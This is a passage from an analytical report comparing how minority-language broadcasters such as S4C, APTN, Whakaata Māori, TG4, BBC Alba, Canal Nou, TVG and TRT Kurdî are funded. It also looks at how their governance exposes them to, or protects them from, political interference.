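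The third decision concerns the BBC's free programmes. Vaizey put their value at £20 million a year in 2010, almost exactly today's figure. Unless the method of valuing them has changed, inflation has cut their real value by more than a third. The law requires 520 hours a year but doesn't set how much the BBC must spend on them. Since 2024 it has also let the two broadcasters agree on a different arrangement. Price (2026) reports in *Language campaigners say 'secret' talks over BBC cuts are threat* that campaigners have obtained redacted papers about talks on reducing the programmes and on replacing S4C's own streaming service with the BBC's. S4C wants the BBC's contribution to rise with inflation.

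S4C also asks for partnerships to make AI strengthen Welsh-language services, according to Nation.Cymru's *S4C urges UK Government to safeguard Welsh language broadcasting*. If ministers agree, the licence fee could pay for some of the AI work in Welsh that companies leave undone.

### Canada's charge on subscribers

The Aboriginal Peoples Television Network (APTN) serves First Nations, Inuit and Métis viewers. It began in 1999, when Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, ordered cable and satellite companies to include the channel in their basic packages and pay it 15 cents a month for each subscriber. Subscribers can't drop the channel to avoid the charge. The rate rose to 25 cents in 2005, 31 cents in 2013 and 35 cents in 2018, or C$4.20 a year per subscriber.

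Indigenous producers had good reason to want a charge of this kind. Much of their earlier television in the north had depended on a federal grant programme, which the government cut by 16% in its 1990 budget. By contrast, the regulator sets APTN's rate, normally when it renews the channel's licence, after publishing the application and hearing from supporters and opponents. This takes months, and renewals are usually years apart. Cabinet appoints the regulator's members and can give it general policy directions, but doesn't set the 35-cent rate.

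In 2013 APTN asked the regulator for a rate of 40 cents and got 31. But every change to the rate has been an increase, and there is no known case of anyone using it to punish the network's journalism. The arrangement is probably the closest broadcasting precedent for a levy on AI companies, because a regulator makes private firms pay for a service they would not choose to fund.

The main weakness of this funding is that viewers are leaving cable. Canada had more than 11 million television subscribers in the early 2010s and now has fewer than 10 million. At 35 cents a month per subscriber, APTN loses C$4.2 million a year for every million who leave, without anyone deciding to cut its funding. In 2024 the regulator ordered large streaming services to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue into funds for production and news, with a small part for Indigenous work. Several companies challenged the order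 in court. A levy on one technology has to be updated when customers move to another, and the companies that gain those customers have a strong incentive to resist.

### Sharing the Swiss fee

RTR, the Romansh broadcaster, is part of the Swiss national broadcaster SRG, and its audience could never support it alone. Households pay a fee of 335 francs a year, and companies above a certain size pay according to their turnover. The German-speaking region raises roughly 70% of SRG's income and keeps less than half, while the French, Italian and Romansh services receive more than their regions pay in. RTR gets about 2%, or some 25 million francs, while about 0.5% of the population speak Romansh as their main language.

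The law requires SRG to serve Romansh speakers but largely lets SRG decide how to divide the money. The government sets the fee, and voters can overrule it. In 2018 nearly 72% voted against abolishing the fee. On 8 March 2026 about 62% rejected a proposal to cut it to 200 francs and exempt all companies, which would have removed about half of SRG's fee income.

Cutting a budget by popular vote is slow. The campaigners began gathering signatures in 2022, so SRG had almost four years to make its case. The government could act faster by ordinance, which did not need a vote in parliament. In 2024, hoping to weaken support for the proposal, it decided to lower the fee to 312 francs in 2027 and 300 in 2029, and to exempt more companies. The initiative failed, but it had already helped to bring about a smaller cut.

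This was political pressure, since many supporters of the proposal accuse SRG of left-wing bias. They were not targeting Romansh news, however, and opponents of the cut cited the smaller languages as a reason to keep the fee. Romansh speakers benefit from sharing a budget with German speakers, because a politician who wants to weaken the German-language newsroom has to threaten the Romansh one too, and that loses votes. But they also bear part of any cuts that SRG makes because of disputes about the German-language service.

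### Sámi services inside national broadcasters

The Sámi are an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and their languages have perhaps 25,000 to 30,000 speakers. *Public Service Media and Digital Innovation* (McElroy and Noonan, 2018) lists NRK Sápmi in Norway and Yle Sápmi in Finland among the members of a world network of Indigenous television broadcasters. Both are departments of national broadcasters, as are the Sámi services in Sweden. The Nordic broadcasters have produced a joint television news programme in Sámi since 2001.

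All three countries once had a licence fee. Finland replaced it with a special tax in 2013, and Sweden introduced an income-based charge in 2019. Norway has funded its national broadcaster from the general budget since 2020, so NRK Sápmi now depends indirectly on the state budget. Parliament decides the broadcaster's total funding, and the broadcaster's managers decide how much goes to Sámi programmes.

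Those managers can change the amount in any annual budget. They can do this faster than a regulator can change APTN's rate, and with much less publicity than a minister would attract by cutting S4C. The legal duties protect the service's existence more than its size. Norway's broadcaster, for example, must provide Sámi programmes daily, but no law fixes how many journalists make them. When a parent broadcaster has to save money, its Sámi department competes with sport and drama for funding. That competition is likely to get harder in Finland, where the parties agreed in 2024 to freeze the national broadcaster's funding for three years.

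On the other hand, a minister who disliked a Sámi report would have to put pressure on the whole national broadcaster, which has many allies and its own lawyers. NRK Sápmi reported prominently on the 2023 protests over wind turbines at Fosen, where Norway's supreme court had ruled that the state's permits violated the rights of Sámi reindeer herders. There is no sign that this coverage cost it money. Whitelaw's plan to spread Welsh programmes over several channels might have given Welsh journalists similar protection, but it would also have left them without their own channel or a separate budget for campaigners to defend.

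### The cost per speaker

S4C's cash income works out to £187 for each of the 538,000 Welsh speakers in the 2021 census, slightly more than the £180 that Nation.Cymru reports as the full household licence fee.

| Service | Money a year | Speakers | Money per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4C, cash only | £100.67 million | 538,000 | £187 |
| S4C, including BBC programmes | £120.75 million | 538,000 | £224 |
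| RTR (Romansh) | about 25 million francs | 40,000–60,000 | 420–625 francs |
| APTN | about C$40 million | about 237,000 | about C$170 |

The lower figure for Romansh speakers counts people who name it as a main language, and the higher one adds others who use it regularly. A franc and a pound are worth roughly the same, so broadcasting in Romansh costs two to three times as much per speaker as in Welsh, although RTR's budget is a quarter of S4C's. Smaller languages can be expected to cost more per speaker, because a newsroom costs much the same for any size of audience. APTN's figure is less comparable, because many of its programmes are in English or French and serve Indigenous people who speak neither Cree nor Inuktitut. The Sámi departments share studios and staff with their parent broadcasters, so a per-speaker figure for them would mean little.

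The figure for Wales somewhat overstates what Welsh speakers receive. According to S4C, people who don't speak Welsh account for 26% of its viewing hours in Wales, and 44% of the hours spent watching sport. But many Welsh speakers rarely watch. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *Review of BBC funding* puts the channel's weekly reach in Wales at 324,000 people in 2022–23, which works out at about £274 of that year's licence fee money for each of them.

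Subscriptions could not easily replace the fee. Even if every Welsh speaker subscribed, including children, each would have to pay about £15.60 a month to match S4C's present cash income. The same sum costs each licence-paying household in the UK between £4 and £5 a year.

Safe and reliable AI would cost far less than broadcasting. In the earlier invented example, it costs $2 million a year for a language of this size, which is under 2% of the cash S4C receives. Even if that guess is five times too low, the work would cost less than a tenth of the channel's budget.

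## Broadcasting paid for by government grants

Whakaata Māori in New Zealand, TG4 in Ireland and BBC Alba in Scotland all depend on government grants, and there is little sign that ministers decide what they say. This is despite the fact that a government can cut a yearly grant in its next budget without changing any law, which seems to give ministers power over the journalists who report on them. The broadcasters' usual problems are having too little money and not knowing how much they will get next year.

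Ministers cannot easily use a grant to control news. They set the total before the year's programmes are made, so a minister who wants to punish one report has to publicly cut funding for cartoons and drama too, which annoys speakers of the language. In all three countries, someone other than the minister also runs the newsroom. In Ireland and Scotland, a larger broadcaster that the grant does not fund runs it.

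### How Māori won a broadcaster

In the mid-1980s New Zealand television carried only a few minutes of Māori a day, and few children were growing up with the language. The campaign group Ngā Kaiwhakapūmau i te Reo took a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates whether the Crown (the state) has broken the Treaty of Waitangi. Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the treaty in 1840, and its Māori text guarantees Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures. In 1986 the Tribunal found that the language was a taonga and that the Crown had to protect it actively. Parliament made Māori an official language the following year.

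The finding left open whether anyone could make the government pay for broadcasting. In 1988 the government split the national broadcasting corporation into two state-owned companies, one for television and one for radio. The law on state-owned companies barred the Crown from acting against the principles of the Treaty. The New Zealand Māori Council and the language campaigners argued that handing the stations to these companies would leave the Crown unable to protect the language on air. Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, lists a 1991 case about radio frequencies and a 1992 case about these broadcasting assets. The 1992 case went on to the Privy Council in London, which was New Zealand's highest court at the time.

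One question for the judges was whether the law could compel the Crown to take positive action, according to the summary in lawreports.nz's *New Zealand Maori Council v Attorney-General* (1994). On 13 December 1993 they ruled against the Māori side, holding that the Crown could transfer the assets because it could still protect the language in other ways, such as by paying for programmes. But they accepted that the Crown had a duty to do what was reasonable in the circumstances to protect the language, which might mean spending less in a recession and more if the language was in serious danger. They also declined to make the losing side pay costs because it had sued for the sake of a taonga and not for private gain, according to the note on *New Zealand Maori Council v Attorney-General of New Zealand* (1994).

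Unlike S4C's old funding formula, this judgment cannot be used to calculate a budget, but it did give Māori broadcasters a credible threat. Before the litigation ended, the government reserved frequencies for Māori and created a funding agency, Te Māngai Pāho.

The threat of a lawsuit still has some force. In 2026 the association of iwi (tribal) radio stations said it would sue if the agency's budget fell further, then withdrew the threat shortly before a budget that contained new money, according to the Otago Daily Times' *$48m boost for Māori broadcasting*. The association's chair also runs Te Hiku Media, the station known for its Māori speech technology. The new money may have had other causes, but a treaty duty makes a government more vulnerable to a lawsuit.

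### A buffer body and a channel

Te Māngai Pāho, set up in 1993, funds programmes rather than making them. It invites producers and stations to apply for money and chooses among them, so ministers do not decide who gets funded. Its money came from the household licence fee until around 2000, when New Zealand abolished the fee and replaced it with a yearly grant. The minister for Māori development appoints the agency's board and can tell it to take account of government policy, so it is a buffer between government and broadcasters, though a fairly weak one.

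A funding agency without a channel depends on other broadcasters' schedules, and Māori campaigners wanted their own channel. A trial service failed in 1997. Parliament passed a law in 2003 to set up a permanent one, Māori Television, which went on air in 2004. It has used the name Whakaata Māori since 2022.

Scoop's *Mâori Television Service Bill* (2002) records that MPs on the Māori Affairs Committee asked for the bill to include the same standards of independence as the legislation for Television New Zealand, the main state broadcaster. The outline of the resulting law, in New Zealand Legislation's *Māori Television Service (Te Aratuku Whakaata Irirangi Māori) Act 2003* (2003), provides for independence only "in certain respects". State Media Monitor, in *Whakaata Māori* (2026), interprets the law as barring the channel's owners from directing its editorial content, and has classed the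 channel as independent every year from 2022 to 2026. Ministers can still influence how much the channel must broadcast and what it has to achieve.

Ministers choose three of the channel's seven board members, and Te Mātāwai, a body that represents iwi and other Māori as guardians of the language, chooses the other four. Parliament created Te Mātāwai through *Te Ture mō Te Reo Māori 2016* (New Zealand Legislation, 2016). Ministers and Te Mātāwai's co-chairs must agree on the board's chair and deputy chair (Te Mātāwai, *Fresh leadership for the Māori Television Service board*). Ministers and Te Mātāwai also both accepted the channel's strategic plan, *Statement of Intent 2021–2024* (Māori Television, 2021).

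This protects better against political appointments than S4C's arrangement, in which a British minister appoints most of the board. Money is again the weak point, because the Crown also pays for Te Mātāwai.

### Following the money in New Zealand

The financial year that began in July 2026 shows where ministers can intervene. Most figures below come from the New Zealand Government's *Estimates of Appropriations 2026/27*, and all are in New Zealand dollars.

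1. *The total.* The government proposes the amounts and Parliament votes on them. Whakaata Māori received $38.3 million, down from $42.3 million the year before, and Te Māngai Pāho $50.3 million, down from $66.3 million. Ministers have a free hand here, within the limits of the Treaty.
2. *Money held back.* The same budget set aside a further $48 million over four years. Potaka (2026), in *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori*, named its purposes, which include new programmes and training. But ministers had not yet decided how to divide it between the agency and the channel, as 1News' *Critics ask where targeted Māori funding is in Budget 2026* (2026) reported. A minister who wanted to reward a friendly broadcaster would find this the easiest place to do it.
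3. *The terms.* Whakaata Māori has an agreement with the ministers for finance and Māori development. It must broadcast at least 6,025 hours a year and cover set shares of the population. The published targets do not mention news, or how many people watch.
4. *The competition for funds.* Te Māngai Pāho has to pass on at least 85% of its grant, about $43 million, to people who make Māori-language content. One round offered $18.5 million for factual programmes, including $4.5 million for news and $3 million for current affairs, according to The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho’s vision for Māori news*. Ministers have no formal part in choosing the winners.
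5. *The programme.* Editors decide what goes in it, and no minister can lawfully order the channel to change a report.

A producer could be four months into the financial year before knowing whether there was any money to hire journalists. The year began on 1 July, applications for the factual round closed on 27 August, and producers were due to hear the results on 30 October.

### Temporary money and the news cuts

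Most of the fall in 2026 came about because temporary funding ended. The 2022 budget gave Te Māngai Pāho an extra $16 million a year and the channel an extra $4 million a year, for two years only, according to Scoop's *Māori Media Sector Funding Announced As Part Of Budget 2022* (2022). Another temporary grant then lasted until mid-2026. If ministers spread the latest $48 million evenly over four years, it will add $12 million a year, or 60% of the $20 million a year that the two bodies lost. Te Māngai Pāho (2026) welcomed the money but warned that it "does not completely remove the pressure" on its budget.

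The cuts seem more like a sign of low priority than a punishment for unwelcome reporting. The previous, Labour-led government had set the date on which the temporary money would end, and the National-led government that wrote the 2026 budget gave back more than half of it. The two bodies' combined budget fell by 18% excluding the new fund, and by about 7% including it.

Te Māngai Pāho had already begun to reorganise news in October 2025 to save money. It cut its grant to *Te Karere*, Television New Zealand's Māori bulletin, from $2.7 million to $1 million, and gave nothing to *The Hui*, a current affairs programme about ten years old (Te Ao Māori News, *Te Karere funding slashed, no pūtea for The Hui*, 2025). The agency's chief executive, Larry Parr, said the change would encourage collaboration and highlight regional journalism, according to RNZ (2025). Only four current affairs programmes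 received funding for 2026.

The savings help pay for Te Iho, a national news hub led by Whakaata Māori. Waatea News' *Te Māngai Pāho Funds Māori News Hub and Regional Providers* (2025) puts the hub's initial grant at up to $1.5 million, with another $4.9 million for six regional newsrooms that supply it with stories. The hub is due to make about 250 television bulletins and 250 radio bulletins a year from late 2026. Radio Waatea, which had made hourly Māori-language bulletins for about twenty years, lost its $1 million contract. Its general manager complained in Scoop's *Disgraceful Decision* that the bulletins would stop on 31 March 2026 with no confirmed replacement. Radio Waatea had an interest in the decision, but The Spinoff's account of the timetable suggests that the hub's bulletins were still months away.

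Pooling stories makes sense when money is short, because six newsrooms need not all send someone to the same press conference, but it also makes Māori news easier to control. Before the change, a politician who wanted to suppress a story faced several national newsrooms with different owners. If the hub supplies most of the national news, much more depends on one editor's willingness to resist pressure. Te Māngai Pāho is also paying for a national team of senior editors to coordinate the system, which brings the funder closer to editorial decisions than when it only paid for separate programmes. A shortage of money reduced the number of independent voices without any minister ordering it.

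The public benefit of this funding is hard to measure. *Social impact of Whakaata Māori far exceeds its funding* (Te Ao Māori News, 2025) reports an estimate by the consultancy Social Ventures Australia that the channel created $114 million of social value in 2023/24, more than twice its operating budget. Such estimates put a price on things like speaking more Māori at home, so the total depends heavily on the prices chosen. The channel also published the estimate itself, and its own newsroom reported it. An independent audience figure would be more convincing.

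### TG4

Irish is Ireland's first official language under the constitution, but it had no television channel until 1996, when the government launched Teilifís na Gaeilge inside the national broadcaster, RTÉ. The channel was renamed TG4 in 1999 and became a separate public body in 2007. It then had its own board and could argue for its own funding, but it lost the protection of RTÉ's larger budget.

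Each autumn the Irish government announces TG4's grant for the following calendar year, and parliament votes on it. The media regulator reviews whether TG4 has enough money and advises the minister, who need not follow the advice. In 2018 the regulator at the time recommended an extra €6 million a year, and the government at first gave much less. TG4 spends most of its programme money with independent producers, and the minister does not choose them.

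The minister has more say over TG4's board than New Zealand's ministers have over Whakaata Māori's. The government appoints ten of the twelve members on the minister's nomination, though for four of them the minister must consider a parliamentary committee's proposals. Staff elect one member, and the director-general holds the remaining seat.

TG4's news has a separate defence because RTÉ produces it. The law requires RTÉ to supply TG4 with an hour of Irish-language programmes a day free of charge, and RTÉ uses much of that hour for the nightly news. RTÉ's editors decide what goes in the bulletin, so a minister who cut TG4's grant over a news item would be punishing people who hadn't made it.

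TG4's managers seem willing to criticise the state that funds them. At the launch of the channel's new season in September 2021, its director-general, Alan Esslemont, accused the state of "a clear lack of ambition" for Irish speakers. Nation.Cymru's *Irish language TV boss slams government’s ‘lack of ambition’ for channel* (2021) reports that TG4 received the equivalent of £35 million for that year, compared with more than £96 million for S4C. Esslemont added that TG4 had a tenth of RTÉ's resources but very similar legal duties.

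After the director-general complained publicly about the budget, the grant rose to about €60 million (roughly £50 million) by 2025, partly to pay for a children's channel. This is modest evidence of independence, because a director-general who expected punishment would have complained in private. The evidence is only modest because ministers probably find a complaint about budgets easier to forgive than an exposé.

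TG4 has around 2% of television viewing in Ireland, a respectable share for a channel in a language that only about 72,000 people speak every day outside school. Some of that viewing is sport, which people can follow without knowing much Irish.

### BBC Alba

Gaelic campaigners won over Conservative ministers in London by stressing jobs and the economy of the islands, according to MacLean's *Gaelic Television*, which draws on interviews with broadcasters and campaigners. The campaigners had no treaty to rely on and, unlike the Welsh, nobody threatening a hunger strike. Their lobbying led to a fund of £9.5 million a year, agreed around 1990, for 200 hours of programmes on existing channels.

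The fund's committee was a buffer body with no channel of its own, so it could not control when its programmes were shown. It spent over £1 million on its best-known project, the soap opera *Machair*, which at first won a 30% audience share in Scotland. Commercial television then moved the programme around the schedule, its audience shrank, and it ended in 1998. By then a new Labour government had cut the fund by £500,000 to spend more on teaching in Gaelic. Nobody had accused the programmes of bias, and no law stopped ministers from moving the money.

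BBC Alba, launched in September 2008, is a partnership between the BBC and MG Alba, the successor to that committee. Its money comes from two governments' decisions:

- The Scottish Government proposes MG Alba's grant each year and the Scottish Parliament votes on it. The law leaves the amount to ministers. The grant was £14.8 million in 2025–26, after an increase of £1.8 million.
- The BBC contributes programmes, staff and transmission from the licence fee, which the UK government sets in London.

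MG Alba spends most of its grant on programmes from independent producers, and the BBC makes the news. According to Azurmendi's *Reforms to the European regional minority-language television corporations* (2013), a joint board with three members from each partner manages the channel. Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, appoints MG Alba's twelve members, but Scottish ministers must approve them. The ministers can also change the grant or attach conditions to it, but they have no formal power over the newsroom, whose money and managers come from the BBC.

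Azurmendi thinks this mixture of appointments and funding explains why MG Alba is weak at making decisions. That may well be true, but the mixture also makes the channel hard for a government to control or close. A government would need influence over the BBC to control BBC Alba's news, and it would have to persuade its partner or take the blame alone if it wanted to close the channel.

The partnership has done less to maintain funding. In 2011–12 MG Alba's public funding fell by about £650,000. MG Alba paid for 384 hours of programmes that year, 23 fewer than the year before, and most of the channel's hours were repeats. The original £9.5 million would be worth more than £20 million today, so the present grant buys considerably less than the fund did before the channel existed.

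The BBC reported a weekly audience of 530,000 after the channel became available across Scotland in June 2011, though Azurmendi found no other source to confirm this figure. Only 57,600 people could speak Gaelic in the 2011 census. MacLean explains that the channel had agreed to audience targets far above the number of speakers and could meet them only by showing sport to people who knew no Gaelic. The funders therefore had considerable influence over the schedule, though they did not dictate the content of the news.

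### Underfunding and interference

Gaelic broadcasters complain above all about their lack of parity with Welsh. The comparison looks different per speaker.

| Service | Grant a year | Speakers | Grant per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaata Māori and Te Māngai Pāho, 2026/27, without the new fund | NZ$88.5 million | 214,000 | NZ$414 (about £180) |
| TG4, 2025 | about €60 million | 195,000 who speak Irish very well | about €310 (£260) |
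| MG Alba, 2025–26, without the BBC's share | £14.8 million | 69,700 | £212 |

S4C's cash income is £187 per Welsh speaker, so none of these services is obviously worse off by this measure. TG4's figure would fall to about €32 per speaker if it included everyone who said in the 2022 census that they could speak Irish, nearly 1.9 million people. MG Alba's real difficulty is also not visible in per-speaker figures. It shows repeats because it has to fill a similar role to S4C's with about a seventh of the cash.

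Interference is harder to measure than funding. The best-known dispute at Māori Television began in 2013, when its programme *Native Affairs* investigated spending at the national trust for Māori-language preschools. The presenter, Mihingarangi Forbes, resigned in 2015, reportedly after managers stopped a further item about the trust, which was one of the Māori organisations that chose most of the channel's board at the time. No minister was involved. Forbes went on to present *The Hui*, which lost its funding in 2025. Giving a community control of appointments limits the government's influence, but powerful people within the community can also object to journalists' work.

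Ireland has a much clearer case of government interference, though it predates TG4. In 1972 the government dismissed RTÉ's entire governing body over a report based on an interview with an IRA leader, and until 1994 it banned broadcast interviews with members of Sinn Féin. RTÉ's income came mainly from the licence fee and advertising at the time, but this steadier funding did not prevent the interference.

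There is no well-known case of a minister ordering TG4, BBC Alba or Whakaata Māori to drop or change a report. This is some evidence that ministers have not done so, since all three employ journalists who would have good reason to make such an order public. The evidence is weaker than it would be for the BBC's main news, because few outside reporters follow Gaelic or Māori programmes closely. It also does not rule out self-censorship, because an editor's decision not to pursue a story in the month before a budget would not become public.

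## Broadcasters that came to speak for a government

Pressure on a newsroom often becomes public only when a government falls or when the staff of a station about to close take over the studio, and much of the evidence about the services below comes from such events. Most of these services became mouthpieces for a government. Radio Free Asia, which broadcasts to Uyghurs and Tibetans with American money, failed differently. The law kept officials out of its newsroom, but they stopped its funding in 2025.

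| Service | Who paid | Who chose its managers | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Bantu (South Africa) | mainly listeners and advertisers | a board that the government appointed | a new board took over its stations as apartheid ended |
| Canal Nou (Valencia, Spain) | the regional government and lenders | the regional government | the government closed it in 2013 |
| TVG (Galicia, Spain) | mainly the regional government | the regional government and its majority in parliament | still on air |
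| TRT Kurdî (Turkey) | the public, largely through special charges | the national government | still on air |
| Hungarian-language media in Romania and Serbia | mainly the Hungarian government | people close to its ruling party or that party's local allies | their patron lost the 2026 election |
| Radio Free Asia (United States) | Congress | its own board, under a federal agency | stopped publishing in October 2025, back on air in February 2026 |

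### Radio Bantu

Under apartheid, South Africa's white government treated black citizens as separate peoples who belonged in separate homelands. In 1960 the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC) began setting up a station for each people's language under the name Radio Bantu. The state intended it as a propaganda channel, as SABC's *About Radio Bantu* now acknowledges. Giving each language its own station was part of this policy because it encouraged Zulu and Xhosa speakers to think of themselves as different nations.

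The SABC got most of its money from licence fees and advertising, but the government appointed its board. Piet Meyer, its chairman from 1959 to 1980, also led the Broederbond, a secret society of Afrikaner nationalists, for much of that time.

According to Sowetan's *Golden decades of black radio on air* (2020), white supervisors wrote the news in Afrikaans and English and sent it to the stations, where black journalists translated it but had no say in the content. The bulletins justified apartheid and either demonised its opponents or left them out.

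They also had little protection if they objected. A witness told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that any white employee could dismiss a black one for being stubborn. Between 1975 and 1985, staff who got a disciplinary hearing could choose to be whipped instead of dismissed. According to the commission's report, which the SABC has put online, a media workers' union later produced a list of people who had been whipped.

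Listeners had few other sources of news. The African National Congress ran Radio Freedom on short wave from friendly African countries, but anyone caught listening could go to prison. In 1962 the SABC introduced FM, which gave much better reception. Cheap FM sets could not pick up short-wave stations, and some historians think this was part of the reason the government liked FM.

Many people wanted the stations anyway. Lekgoathi's *Ndebele Radio under Apartheid, 1983–1994* (2012) argues that Radio Ndebele carried propaganda but flourished because its listeners wanted to hear their own language. In another article, Lekgoathi adds that Ndebele speakers had pressed for the station, and that it helped turn a nearly extinct language into a written one that schools could teach.

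Control was also looser outside the news. The makers of Zulu radio plays undermined the service's purpose with rich stories about black life, according to The Conversation. Plays written in Zulu were presumably harder to police than translated bulletins, which a supervisor could compare with the originals.

The stations outlasted apartheid. In 1993, a year before the first democratic election, the SABC got a new board after public hearings. The board inherited trained staff and millions of listeners, which would have taken many years to build up. The SABC's Zulu station, now called Ukhozi FM, has one of the largest radio audiences in Africa. But interference did not end for good. In 2016 the SABC's managers banned footage of violent protests and dismissed eight journalists who had objected.

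### Canal Nou and À Punt

The Valencian region of Spain created a public broadcaster in 1984, soon after passing a law to promote Valencian, the local form of Catalan. Its main channel, Canal Nou, went on air in 1989. *Masegada, humiliada... tancada* (2013), a history in the Valencian news magazine El Temps, says that successive regional governments used the broadcaster as they pleased. Xelo Vicente, who worked in the newsroom, told The Irish Times that there had been "enormous manipulation" since the conservative Popular Party took power in 1995 (*Spanish broadcaster RTTV gets new lease of life as end looms*).

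The channel also became expensive. Frederic Ferri, a former news editor, recalls in El Temps' *El nou Canal 9* (2013) that Eduardo Zaplana, the regional president from 1995, changed the law to let the broadcaster borrow. By 2013 it owed €1.1 billion.

The best evidence about Canal Nou's news coverage concerns a single event. On 3 July 2006 a metro train derailed in Valencia, killing 43 people and injuring 47. Canal Nou did not interrupt its programmes. According to the Spanish magazine La Marea, its midday news began almost an hour after the crash and opened with pictures of a Valencian landmark and a reminder that the Pope would visit the city in five days, before turning to the derailment.

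La Marea's *Una web muestra la manipulación informativa y política del accidente del metro* reports that, according to a journalist at the channel, staff had been told how to report the crash without spoiling the visit. An academic study, *Informative censorship and webdocumentary*, treats the coverage as the extreme case of a broadcaster that had come to project the Popular Party's political programme. The victims' families gathered in a central square every month for years, asking who was responsible. In 2020 four former managers of the rail company pleaded guilty.

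Valencians could follow the story in Spanish through national newspapers and channels. The main alternative in their own language was TV3, the public channel of neighbouring Catalonia. An association had relayed it to Valencia since the 1980s, but switched off its transmitters in 2011 after the regional government fined it heavily.

In November 2013 a court annulled the dismissal of about a thousand of the broadcaster's employees. The same day, the regional president, Alberto Fabra, announced that he would close the broadcaster, saying he would not shut a school or a hospital to keep it open. The board resigned, and the staff ran the channels themselves for the last few weeks. Global Voices' *Story of a Democratic Blackout* (2013) describes how they gave airtime to people the channel had shut out for years and asked the metro victims for forgiveness. La Marea reports that the audience share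 on one of those days was 9.4%, a third higher than usual. Some viewers were no doubt curious to watch a television station close, so the rise is only weak evidence that censorship had kept people away.

Critics quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Cronyism, censorship, and scandal rack Spanish... public TV?* thought the journalists deserved as much blame as the politicians, and saw the affair as a reason to stop funding such broadcasters. It is fair to ask why so many journalists spoke out only when they had nothing left to lose. But people involved told López-Olano (2016), in *Destellos en el túnel*, that the news became more open during the channel's final phase, so not everyone had simply gone along with the censorship.

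Valencia then had no television channel of its own for more than four years, so Valencian speakers lost cartoons and films in their language as well as the propaganda. A new regional government created À Punt, which began broadcasting in 2018. Its founding law required a three-fifths majority in parliament to appoint the governing council, so that no government could easily choose it alone. The Popular Party returned to power in 2023 and replaced that law with one that lets the governing majority choose the board if wider agreement fails.

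Floods killed more than 220 people in the region in October 2024, and the regional president, Carlos Mazón, faced large protests over late warnings. À Punt won praise for its coverage. The channel later removed Iván Esteve, the head of news who had led that coverage, according to Ground News' *À Punt, Victim of the Same Story that Ended Channel 9*, which summarises a Spanish report. The trade union CCOO complains that the channel broadcast a bullfight during a demonstration against Mazón. Neither decision proves that a politician gave an order. Still, the channel should have a good explanation for replacing the person responsible for its best journalism, especially soon after a change in who appoints its board.

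### TVG

Galicia's public television, TVG, has broadcast in Galician since 1985. The Popular Party has governed this region of north-western Spain since 2009. TVG is harder to judge than Canal Nou, because no closure or change of government has led its managers to talk. The evidence comes mainly from employees, unions and opposition politicians.

Employees complain that insecure jobs make manipulation possible. De Francisco, a journalist who joined in 1998, told La Marea (2023) that manipulation had grown steadily cruder and more obvious. She said about 40% of the staff had temporary contracts and were the easiest to pressure. Managers punished anyone who protested or refused work on professional grounds.

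Staff began wearing black on Fridays in 2018, and had done so almost 400 times by late 2025. Managers have also moved people between jobs. One journalist with about thirty years' experience went from television to radio after publishing harsh criticism of Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the former regional president who now leads the party nationally. The staff committee, quoted by the news site Metropolitano, sarcastically called this a coincidence. Galicia's professional association of journalists asked management to explain the transfers in detail.

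In October 2024 the staff began a longer strike over what they saw as the dismantling of the public service, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Galicia* (2024). TVG had replaced a magazine programme that had run for almost thirty years with one made by an outside company. Such a company depends on the broadcaster for its next contract, so its journalists may find it harder to object than permanent employees do.

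The strikers also opposed a new media law, which the regional parliament passed in 2025. They feared the law would let the ruling party elect the broadcaster's head without any opposition votes.

According to Metropolitano, management reported that only 27.7% of employees took part on one earlier strike day, and it stressed that the strike did not have unanimous support. That figure is hard to interpret because so many employees have temporary contracts and fear for their jobs. The introduction to the new law, published by the Parlamento de Galicia (2025), calls the broadcaster's contribution to making Galician a normal language of public life undeniable. This is plausible, and the striking journalists would probably agree, but it does not address their complaint about the news.

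In June 2026, two opposition members of the European Parliament accused TVG of censorship in its report on a session in Strasbourg, according to Ground News (2026). Politicians everywhere complain about their coverage, so the accusation is weak evidence. An independent count of who gets airtime would be much better. Galicians also understand Spanish and can watch every national channel, which makes it harder for TVG to hide a major story from them.

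### TRT Kurdî

Many of Turkey's Kurds have had far fewer alternatives in their own language. The state banned Kurdish broadcasting for decades and began to allow it only in the early 2000s, for a few hours a week. On 1 January 2009 the state broadcaster, TRT, launched a full-time Kurdish channel, TRT 6, now called TRT Kurdî. TRT's income came largely from a share of electricity bills and a charge on devices such as televisions. The government chose its director-general, and since 2018 the president has done so directly.

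While the government was opening its own Kurdish channel, prosecutors were pursuing independent Kurdish journalists. In 2010 a court sentenced Vedat Kurşun, an editor of the Kurdish daily *Azadiya Welat*, to more than 166 years in prison for spreading terrorist propaganda, though he later received a much shorter sentence. Another court sentenced one of his successors to 138 years. In 2016, after a failed coup, the government closed the newspaper by emergency decree. It also closed Zarok TV, a channel that dubbed children's cartoons into Kurdish, but let it reopen within months.

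Of Turkey's 477 television channels, only the state-run TRT Kurdî carries news in Kurdish, according to Botan Times' *Four News Sites for 25 Million*. None of the country's 1,866 newspapers publishes daily in the language. Kurds can read Turkish news and watch satellite channels from abroad, but the state is their only source of Kurdish news from a broadcaster based in Turkey.

*Reproduction of the Kurdish Cultural Identity in TRT Kurdî* analyses the channel's drama series *Ciran Ciran* and argues that the channel defines what a Kurd should be by the state's own norms. The show *Pivaz* was cruder. Gergerlioğlu reports in *Turkish state-run TV channel TRT Kurdi slanders pro-Kurdish HDP in biased depiction* that it showed officials of the HDP, a legal pro-Kurdish party with seats in parliament, threatening to blow up families' houses and telling reporters that they would be shot. The singer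 Rojin, who presented a programme for women, left the channel within months of its launch and complained about restrictions on her work.

The channel's defenders point out that it was the first full-time legal channel in a language that Turkish officials had once denied existed. It employed Kurdish presenters and musicians openly, and made it harder for any later government to treat the language as a threat. In *Kurdish broadcasting via state TV in Turkey*, Arsan (2018) surveyed Kurds in the south-east and west of the country. People who saw themselves primarily as Sunni Muslims enjoyed the channel, while those who saw themselves primarily as Kurdish rejected it and were especially critical of its news. Of the survey's 393 respondents, 59% did not trust the channel's news, according to an encyclopedia article, *TRT 6*.

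So a large minority did trust it or had no firm view. The survey measures trust, not accuracy, and 393 people cannot represent all of Turkey's Kurds. But the split suggests that speaking people's language is not enough to win their trust, especially when the same state is jailing others for what they publish in it.

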